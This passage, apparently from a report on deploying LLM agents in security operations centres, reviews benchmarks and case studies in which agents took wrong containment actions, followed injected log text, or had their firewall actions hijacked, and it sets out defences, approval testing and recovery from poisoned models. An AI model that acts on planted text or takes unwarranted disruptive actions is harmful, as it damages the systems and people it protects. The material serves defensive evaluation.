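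The agent can search logs, open emails and alerts, isolate a machine, block a domain, reset a user's account and submit a report. Each piece of evidence has a trust label, and every scenario includes injected text. Containment scores depend on what the agent did, regardless of what it wrote in its report.

Barnes ran four models through 40 episodes each. The fourth column below gives the share of episodes with a wrong action, counting only episodes in which the agent acted. It is calculated from the second and third columns.

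| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Wrong, among episodes with any | Actions after checking trusted evidence | Average step of first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

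Barnes's main finding is that all four models identified the real threat when they acted, but lacked restraint and also acted against innocent targets. The results tables don't list how often each model contained the right target, so the identification claim is harder to check than the restraint claim.

Sonnet looks the most careful, but mainly because it acted in fewer episodes (25 of 40). When it did act, it made at least one mistake about as often as DeepSeek. In the other 15 episodes, it contained nothing and the attacker carried on, which OpenSec doesn't penalise.

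The results for evidence checks are more worrying, because even DeepSeek retrieved trusted evidence about the target before only 54% of its actions. Ordinary software could enforce this check by refusing to isolate a machine until the agent has retrieved a trusted record about it, but the agent could still misread the record.

Whether the agents acted too readily also depends on how much harm wrong actions and delays cause. The agents took about 0.43 wrong actions for each correct one, so roughly 70% of their actions were right. That is well above both thresholds in the invented example, and a SOC might accept it for laptops. It would be much harder to accept for servers, especially since GPT-5.2 typically acted after using only about a quarter of the available steps. But acting early can also help, as in the episode Barnes uses as an illustration, where GPT-5.2 acted before the attacker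 reached a second machine.

OpenSec's overall score doesn't show this trade-off. A correct containment earns one point and a wrong one loses half a point, so acting raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds one third. Barnes also caps the deductions, which favors indiscriminate action even more. Sonnet had the fewest episodes with mistakes but the lowest score, while DeepSeek had the highest score. A SOC that compared products by such a score could easily choose the wrong one.

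Barnes divided the injected text into three tiers and counted an injection as successful if the agent's action used a detail, such as a domain name, that appeared only in that text.

| Model | Obvious orders | Text that fits the SOC's work | Complex or multilingual text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 25% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 | 7% | 15% | 5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 5% | 15% | 10% |

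As in Pandey and Bhujang's tests, plausible text worked better for attackers than crude orders. GPT-5.2 never followed an obvious order, yet it took a wrong action in more episodes than any other model, so resistance to injection seems to be separate from restraint.

With 40 episodes per model, the containment rates in the first table have margins of error of up to about 15 percentage points. The paper gives the number of standard scenarios as 20 in one place and 40 in another, and if Barnes ran 20 scenarios twice, the results are even less certain. Every episode contains a real attack, so the test can't show whether an agent would leave a pure false alarm alone. The prompt listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the agents to use them. Newer models may behave differently.

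Training doesn't automatically fix the problem. A small open model that Barnes trained on OpenSec's scoring still took a wrong action in 70% of episodes.

### Restricting where an action gets its target

Neaves's chatbots had no access to a firewall, so the last step in the earlier example of a stranger's failed login was an inference. A 2026 case study by Nguyen demonstrates that step on a deployed security system, in which a language model reads logs and can change firewall rules without approval. The attacker had no access to the SOC and could only generate activity on a machine that the system monitored. Nguyen calls the attack "actuator hijacking" because it takes over the part of the system that acts.

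Without defences, the attack steered the system's actions in three of eight scenarios. In one, the system blocked the gateway that connects its own network to others. With the full defence, the attack failed in all eight.

Under this defence, every argument of a privileged action, such as the address to block, must come from a trusted field that software has parsed from the record. The model can't supply an argument from its own free text, because the attacker may have influenced that text. In the failed-login example, this rule would stop the tool from blocking the payroll computer's address at the firewall.

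Nguyen tested one model on one deployment, in only eight scenarios. No attack succeeded, but by the formula used earlier for zero successes, the true success rate could still be as high as 37%. How the defence works is a better reason to adopt it than this result, and also shows which attacks it doesn't stop. A trusted field can contain a false value, such as the forged addresses in the Tor attack. The gateway's real address may appear in many trusted records, so a deceived model could still select it unless another rule protects the gateway. The defence also doesn't stop an attacker who wants the tool to do nothing, because inaction requires no arguments.

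In *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, Addington describes a broader version called Agent-Lock, ordinary software that sits between the agent and its tools and allows, blocks or escalates each proposed action. In 50 synthetic incidents using GPT-4, it stopped all the harmful actions, but the share of real threats that the agent handled correctly fell from 98% to 94%. Eight of ten injections succeeded when the check on evidence sources was switched off, and none succeeded when it was on.

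These results support Nguyen's approach, but they are hard to reconcile. With no safeguards, the agent took harmful actions in only 22% of a group of 15 cases that included the ten injections. If eight injections had succeeded, the rate would have been at least 53%. The paper doesn't explain why removing one safeguard produced a worse result than having none. The checks took an average of 54 milliseconds, compared with two to five seconds for the model's reasoning, so automatic limits like these preserve the speed that makes unattended action attractive.

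### Setting limits for each action

The right limits for an action depend on what damage it could do and how that damage could be undone. The settings below are invented starting points for a medium-sized company.

| Action | Always needs approval for | Unattended cap | Expires after | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine a file | Operating-system files and essential business programs | 10 machines an hour | No expiry | Restore the stored copy |
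| Isolate a machine | Servers and the SOC's own machines | 5 an hour | 1 hour | Release it from a console that remains connected |
| Disable an account | Administrators and accounts that run services | 3 an hour | 1 hour | Re-enable it from a separate emergency account |
| Block an address | The company's gateway, internal systems and main suppliers | 20 an hour | 24 hours | Delete the block |
| Change any other firewall rule | Every change | None | Set by the approver | Restore the saved configuration |

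*Protected assets.* A list of protected assets is the strongest defence against the most damaging actions an attacker can induce, because nothing the attacker writes in a log can change the list. Agent-Lock sensibly treats any machine missing from the inventory as critical. Addington also offers a proof that no disruptive action aimed at a critical machine can get through, provided that the inventory is correct, the tools do only what the agent asked, and the attacker can't edit the list. But a firewall change elsewhere can cut off a domain controller without naming it as the target. Agent-Lock's design includes another check to keep identity and monitoring systems reachable, but the experiments didn't test it.

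The list also has a drawback, because a SOC will want to protect its backups and identity services from its own tool, and Kutscher says ransomware groups attack these same systems. An alert about one of them should therefore page someone immediately.

Rate caps need both a short and a long window. Agent-Lock escalates when an agent takes more than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds, but this rule alone would still allow 180 an hour. If each action has its own cap, an attacker could use all the caps at once, so a shared budget should also limit the total estimated cost. Addington's experiments didn't cover limits on sequences of actions, so there is no measurement of how well the 60-second rule works.

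Isolating a machine for an hour disrupts work much less than isolating it until someone notices on Monday. The drawback is that a real intruder may wait for the isolation to end. The tool should ask a person to renew it shortly before it expires, and the case should stay open if nobody answers. Letting a block on an address expire is less risky, because an attacker can often switch to another address anyway.

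An action documented as reversible may not be reversible in practice. In Enriquez's test, the accounts Defender disabled included the domain administrator's, so anyone who had planned to use that account to undo the damage would have been locked out. Agent-Lock requires each proposal to include a rollback plan, but the agent writes the plan. Before the SOC automates an action, someone should carry it out on a test machine and time the recovery, using only the accounts and connections that would still work afterward. This rehearsal also helps the SOC prepare for a faulty update.

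Some losses remain after a successful rollback. If an agent kills a backup process because it mistakes heavy activity for an attack, restarting the process won't recover data that the company lost in the meantime.

### Whether a person would catch the mistake

Human approval is the usual safeguard for actions too dangerous to automate, but there is surprisingly little data on how well it works. The Australian Signals Directorate names overreliance on AI and oversight fatigue as risks, and tells buyers to ask vendors how they prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. The agency doesn't say how often analysts approve wrong actions. Addington calls human review effective but too slow, without measuring its effectiveness or its speed. A SOC therefore can't assume that approval will stop any particular share of the actions an attacker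 induces.

The number of requests alone is a reason for doubt. The detector in the earlier example raises about 1,100 alerts a day. If each led to a request that took two minutes to review, the reviews would take the SOC about 37 hours a day, enough to occupy nearly five analysts full time. Analysts would probably spend less than two minutes on each request.

A more accurate tool makes careless approval harder to detect. If 99 of every 100 proposals are right, an analyst who approves them all without reading them is also right 99% of the time. This analyst would look excellent in the SOC's records until an attacker used poisoned input to trigger a wrong proposal.

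The analyst also needs evidence the attacker hasn't influenced, because an agent's summary can make a planted claim more persuasive, as in the AIOpsDoom experiments. The approval screen should show the original records, mark the fields an outsider could have written, and state what the action would interrupt. When the action affects an account, the most useful item on the screen may be the owner's phone number, taken from a directory the attacker can't edit.

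A SOC can test its approvers by mixing staged false proposals with real ones on a copy of the system where approval has no effect. Analysts should know that they will be tested but not when. The SOC then records how many false proposals they reject, how many correct ones they reject by mistake, and how long they take. It can repeat the test with a longer queue, at the end of a shift, and with the tool's recommendation hidden until the analyst has made a first judgment. If rejections rise when the recommendation is hidden, automation bias is a likely cause. If they fall as the queue grows, the SOC is asking for too many approvals.

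If analysts approve 12 of 20 staged false proposals, approval would stop only about 40% of the induced actions that resemble them, and the SOC would have to rely on protected assets and caps for the rest. The analysts' response times also help estimate how much damage an intruder could do while the tool waits, which is an input to the decision rule.

The SOC must also decide in advance what happens when nobody answers an approval request. For an ordinary laptop, the tool might isolate it after five minutes and release it an hour later. For a domain controller, it should keep calling people until someone answers. Letting the tool take low-impact, reversible actions on its own, up to a set limit, would leave analysts with fewer requests, perhaps ten a day instead of hundreds, and enough time to phone the person whose account they are about to disable.

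## Putting the tool into service and keeping the evidence current

Once a SOC has set limits for each action, it can hand the actions over to the tool a few at a time, which limits the damage from faults that appear only on live data. The SOC also has to keep testing, because a vendor may replace the model a week after the first tests end.

### From watching to acting

Tom Findling, who runs the vendor Conifers.ai, recommends in SC Media's *CISOs no longer get to choose because AI is redefining the SOC* running AI investigations alongside human ones, comparing the outcomes, and giving the AI a larger role where it does well. A SOC also needs to decide in advance what would make it take that role away. The table gives invented starting points for a medium-sized company that wants its tool to isolate laptops.

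| Stage | What the tool may do | Start when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Record its verdicts and proposed actions | The SOC knows who can write to each input, and the tool has no credentials for containment | The tool misses a staged intrusion that an existing rule catches |
| Recommendations only | Propose actions to analysts | The tool has run for 30 days in shadow mode and passed its tests with falsified inputs | Analysts approve more than one in ten staged false proposals |
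| Reversible actions on a few machines | Isolate any of 150 pilot laptops for an hour | Its last 300 proposed isolations were correct, and the SOC has rehearsed releasing a laptop | A release fails, or the tool acts outside the pilot group |
| Wider use | Isolate any ordinary laptop, up to the hourly cap | The pilot has run for 60 days without a stop | The tool misses two planted intrusions in a row, or an outsider's text causes an isolation |

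In the last two stages, stopping means the tool goes back to making recommendations until someone has found the cause. The analyst on duty needs the authority to do this at night, and a switch that works even if the tool fails. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise advises organisations to define the conditions for disabling an AI tool's autonomy (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025).

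The 30 days come from advice on a related problem. In *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute recommend collecting at least 30 days of data on how AI agents behave before tuning the rules for monitoring them. Pogorelec points out that the riskiest agents keep running during that month. Shadow mode avoids this drawback because the SOC can learn which searches its agent normally makes before the agent can do any harm.

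### How many correct isolations are enough

Suppose the SOC wants to show that fewer than one isolation in 1,000 hits a healthy machine. By the one-sided version of the bound used for prompt injection, the number of correct isolations in a row that it needs is the $n$ at which $0.999^n$ falls to 5%:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

It takes about 3,000 consecutive correct isolations to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. If one is a mistake, it takes about 4,700 isolations in total.

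| Wrongful-isolation rate to rule out | Correct isolations needed in a row | Time at five a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 12 days |
| 1% | 299 | 60 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 20 months |

Few tools stay unchanged for 20 months, so a medium-sized SOC will rarely be able to show a rate of 0.1% for the version it is running. It probably doesn't need to for ordinary laptops, since a missed attack in the earlier example cost 40 times as much as a false isolation. The lower rate matters more for servers, but a company that isolates one server a month would need 250 years to collect 3,000 cases, so a good record can't justify isolating servers without approval.

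A vendor could collect 3,000 isolations from its customers in a few days. That helps if they all come from the same version of the tool with similar settings, and if most of them don't come from one outbreak on many machines.

Clean shadow data also doesn't show how the tool handles poisoned inputs, however much of it there is. The calculation assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, and an attacker who forges a record creates a case that doesn't. If none of the 3,000 cases contained a forged record, the SOC hasn't tested the tool under attack, and its failure rate there could be anything from 0% to 100%. The SOC should keep a separate count for staged attacks with falsified inputs. About 300 different staged attacks without a failure would support a failure rate below 1%, but only for attacks like those the testers thought of.

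### Agreement with analysts

The easiest way to check the tool's shadow decisions is to compare them with the analysts' verdicts. But high agreement, like high accuracy, can mislead when real intrusions are rare. If 20 of 1,000 alerts are real intrusions, a tool that closed every alert would miss all 20 and still agree with perfect analysts 98% of the time.

Agreement between the tool and the analyst also hides mistakes they share, as with CrowdStrike's accuracy rating. If a forged record of IT approval fools both of them in five of the 20 intrusions, the comparison counts those five missed intrusions as successes. A second analyst who read the same record would probably make the same mistake.

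The SOC should check every proposed isolation and a random sample of closed alerts against a source the attacker couldn't have written to, such as the IT department's list of approved work. These checks take time, which is another reason to start with a small group of machines.

### Two trusted updates that broke computers

In two of the worst failures of security software, a vendor sent a faulty update to customers who had good reason to trust it. Neither failure involved AI or an attacker.

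On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released a new definition file, which its software uses to recognize malware. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010) warned that the software now identified svchost.exe, an essential Windows file, as malicious on computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3. The software quarantined the file and the computers shut down, according to Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*. AFP's *McAfee: rogue anti-virus slipped quality controls* (2010) describes endless restarts at universities, hospitals and businesses, although McAfee estimated that the fault affected less than 0.5% of its customers.

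Quarantining a file is normally easy to undo. But DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* explains that the affected computers lost their network connection, so the central tool that had distributed the bad update couldn't send them a repair.

McAfee blamed a recent change to its test environment. The details come second-hand from 404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010), written by a customer who attended a McAfee engineer's talk. An engineer had altered the environment to match a government customer's computers, and nobody changed it back. The tests then missed the fault on Windows XP Service Pack 3.

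CrowdStrike's outage on 19 July 2024 sent more than 8 million Windows systems into restart loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces it to a mismatch that had existed since February:

1. A new version of the sensor introduced a template for detection rules. The template defined 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20.
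2. In testing, the rules contained a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. The first rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers had the same wildcard and worked normally.
3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The program that checked new rules assumed the sensor would supply all 21 values, so it approved them.
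4. The sensor tried to read the 21st value, went past the end of the list in the computer's memory, and crashed Windows.

The earlier rules had run without problems, but none of them used that field, so their record was no evidence about the first rule that did. A backdoor in a model can stay hidden in much the same way.

A staged release sends each update to a small group first, then to larger ones, and waits between them. Monitoring during the release has to catch crashes, lost connections and sudden jumps in the number of quarantined files. Some of this monitoring must run outside the product, because a crashed computer sends no alerts. The SOC should also practise withdrawing an update from a machine that has lost its network connection.

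The size and make-up of the first group both matter. A fault that affects 2% of machines at random has a 64% chance of appearing among 50 laptops and a 95% chance among 150. But a fault that affects only one version of Windows will not appear unless the group includes that version.

After the 2010 failure, McAfee promised extra checks on any update that affected critical system files. The engineer at the talk acknowledged that McAfee had lacked a quick way to withdraw a bad file. He also described plans for three rounds of testing before each release and a laboratory where customers could submit their standard setups. Neither account shows how many of these plans McAfee carried out.

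CrowdStrike made more specific changes, adding checks on the number of fields both when it builds the sensor and while the sensor runs. It also began testing every field with specific values and hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code. It now releases new rules to one group of machines at a time, collecting data from each group before moving to the next, and lets customers choose when and where they receive them. A commenter on the SANS Internet Storm Center site had already described staging McAfee's updates after the 2010 failure.

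Delaying an update is risky because a new rule may be the only thing that detects a new attack. 404 Tech Support also asks what would happen if every customer waited for someone else to find the faults. It describes a sensible compromise that customers had requested, in which a few test machines get each update immediately and the rest get it after a set time, such as four hours.

The SOC still needs the poisoning tests, because a staged release won't catch a backdoor. The tool will work normally on the first group of machines unless the attacker uses the trigger on one of them.

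### When to test again

Megas and colleagues warn that sometimes the only way to learn how a change will affect a model is to make the change and test the result. They recommend recording every change to the software, settings and training data. A SOC can use this record to decide what to retest.

| Change | What could go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Old attacks fail but new ones work | Clean tests, replayed incidents and new injection texts |
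| New prompt | A sentence meant to reduce false alarms makes the tool accept excuses | Replayed incidents and injection tests |
| New data source | Outsiders can write to another field | The trace of who can write to it, and injections through it |
| New permission | An old mistake does more damage | Tests of the caps, the protected assets and the recovery |

Permissions that seem harmless individually can be risky in combination. The specialists cited by Pogorelec warn against a single agent that can read sensitive data, read untrusted content and communicate externally. An LLM analyst usually does the first two already, so letting it email suppliers would add the third.

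After a model update, the count of correct isolations should restart at zero. The SOC can recover some of the evidence by running its stored cases through the new version, which might take hours instead of 20 months. It should also run the new version in shadow mode alongside the old one and review every case where their outputs differ. Neither check covers attacks that are missing from both the stored cases and the current data.

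Some tools change without getting a new version number. Megas and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from each day's activity. An attacker repeatedly triggers its alarm without doing any damage, until the model learns to treat the behaviour as harmless and stops reporting it. A tool like this needs retesting on a schedule, perhaps monthly, and so does any hosted model that the vendor can change without notice.

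### Planting intrusions to reveal lost detection

Between full tests, the SOC can stage a small intrusion on a spare machine every day and check that the tool raises an alert. If it doesn't, a sensor may have stopped reporting, a parser may have dropped a field, or the model may have got worse.

One missed intrusion is weak evidence that the tool has got worse, because even a good tool misses some. Suppose the tool normally catches 95% of planted intrusions, one is planted each day, and the SOC investigates after two misses in a row. While the tool works normally, the SOC would investigate needlessly about once every 420 days. If detection dropped to 50%, the SOC would investigate after six days on average, and if detection stopped completely, after two.

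The planted intrusions should vary in technique and arrive through different data sources, since repeating the same attack every day would test only one detection. Some should include a forged record or an injected sentence. The tool must not be able to recognise them as planted, and nobody should exempt the spare machine from alerts, because an intruder could then hide on it.

The SOC must also keep the tool from learning from the planted intrusions. If an analyst closes each one as "harmless test", the tool may learn the same lesson as the model in the Megas example and ignore a real attack. The list of planted intrusions should be stored where the tool can't read it.

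### Restoring a poisoned tool

Restoring last week's backup of a poisoned model may not help, because the backup may be poisoned too. For example, if an intruder got a false verdict into the case history on 3 March and the SOC discovers it on 20 April, a backup from 13 April may have been trained on that verdict. Even a clean model will go wrong again if it retrains on the same bad labels or reads the same false notes.

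1. *Stop the tool from acting and learning.* The SOC relies on conventional rules and human analysts in the meantime. It keeps copies of the model, the memory and the logs for the investigation.
2. *Find the first bad entry.* The date that matters is 3 March, when the poisoning began.
3. *Correct the labels.* Someone removes the false verdict and reviews every later verdict that relied on it.
4. *Restore or retrain the model.* The SOC uses a backup from before 3 March, or retrains on the corrected labels. Megas and colleagues advise testing backups of models and datasets for poisoning before using them, and checking the restored tool again for anything that remains.
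5. *Rebuild the memory.* The SOC goes back to the memory as it was before 3 March and adds only later notes whose sources it can trace. If the tool didn't record its sources, the safest choice is to discard everything since that date.
6. *Review what the tool did.* Alerts that it closed during those seven weeks may hide intrusions, and some of its blocks may still be in place.
7. *Start again in shadow mode.* The tests should include the attack that succeeded.

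A SOC that kept backups for only 30 days would have no clean copy in this example. The restored model also lacks seven weeks of training on new malware, so its detection rate may fall for a while. If the vendor trained the poisoned model, the customer can't do the fourth step and has to wait for the vendor to do it.

Official advice on AI incidents is still developing. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to extend its incident-response guide to AI, with related guidance on incidents involving training data, models and agents.

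### What to demand from a supplier

Much of this depends on information that only the vendor has. Megas and colleagues recommend requiring vendors to disclose the scope of their models and data and to provide support during incidents. A SOC can ask for more specific evidence before it signs the contract.

| Subject | Useful evidence | Not enough on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary performance | Numbers of attacks, misses and false alarms, with the product version and settings | One accuracy percentage |
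| Poisoning | How many poisoned samples it took to change a verdict, including in a targeted attack | A statement that the training data is secure |
| Prompt injection | Attempts per scenario, and whether the testers could adapt | A list of guardrails |
| Changes | Advance notice of new models, prompts and data sources, and a right to delay them | Release notes after the change |
| Updates | The size of each release group, the waiting time and the measured time to withdraw an update | A promise that staff test every update |
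| Recovery | The age of the oldest usable backup and the result of a rehearsed restoration | A statement that backups exist |

Guardrails, which limit what a model may do or say, can't replace test results, though they are the most tempting substitute. Pylarinos argues in Computer Weekly that guardrails are necessary but don't show that a system is resilient, and says his company's testers often get past basic safeguards quickly.

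A vendor may refuse to publish its test results because they would help attackers. That is a fair reason not to publish them, but the vendor can still show them to a customer in confidence or let an outside tester confirm them. If it won't do either, the SOC has only the vendor's word for the results and should limit the tool to recommending actions.

### What standards and laws require

None of the main standards and laws appears to require an independent test in which someone tries to poison a security tool.

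NIST's AI 100-2 report, updated in 2025, defines the types of poisoning and describes defences and their limits. It provides a shared vocabulary but sets no test to pass. The Cyber AI Profile, by Megas and colleagues, is more practical and recommends adversarial testing before an organisation adopts another company's AI. But it is voluntary, and NIST's project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI), lists it as still under review after the public comments.

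The non-binding 2025 joint guidance on AI data security, from American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, recommends tracking where data came from, using digital signatures to reveal tampering, and checking for poisoned data. EN 304 223, the baseline standard for AI security from the European standards body ETSI, comes closest to requiring independent testing. It requires developers to test their systems' security before release but only recommends that the testers be independent. The standard applies where a contract or law refers to it, or where a company chooses to follow it.

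The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and classes many security products as "important". Antivirus software and SIEMs are in the first class, which manufacturers can assess themselves if they follow the relevant harmonised standards. Firewalls and intrusion detection systems are in the second class, which requires an outside assessment. The Act requires regular security testing but doesn't prescribe a poisoning test, though an assessor might ask about poisoning. The Act's main duties apply from December 2027.

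The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate measures against data poisoning, but most SOC tools probably fall outside that category. AI can count as high-risk when it serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure, but according to the Act's introductory text, components used solely for cybersecurity shouldn't qualify. A tool with a second use might qualify. For example, if a company also used its monitoring software to evaluate employees' performance, the rules on AI in employment could apply. Even then, the provider could usually carry out the compliance assessment itself.

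A SOC that wants an independent poisoning test has to write it into the contract. The clause should specify the product version, the kinds of attack and a fixed number of attempts for the testers, and require a new test after each major change to the model.
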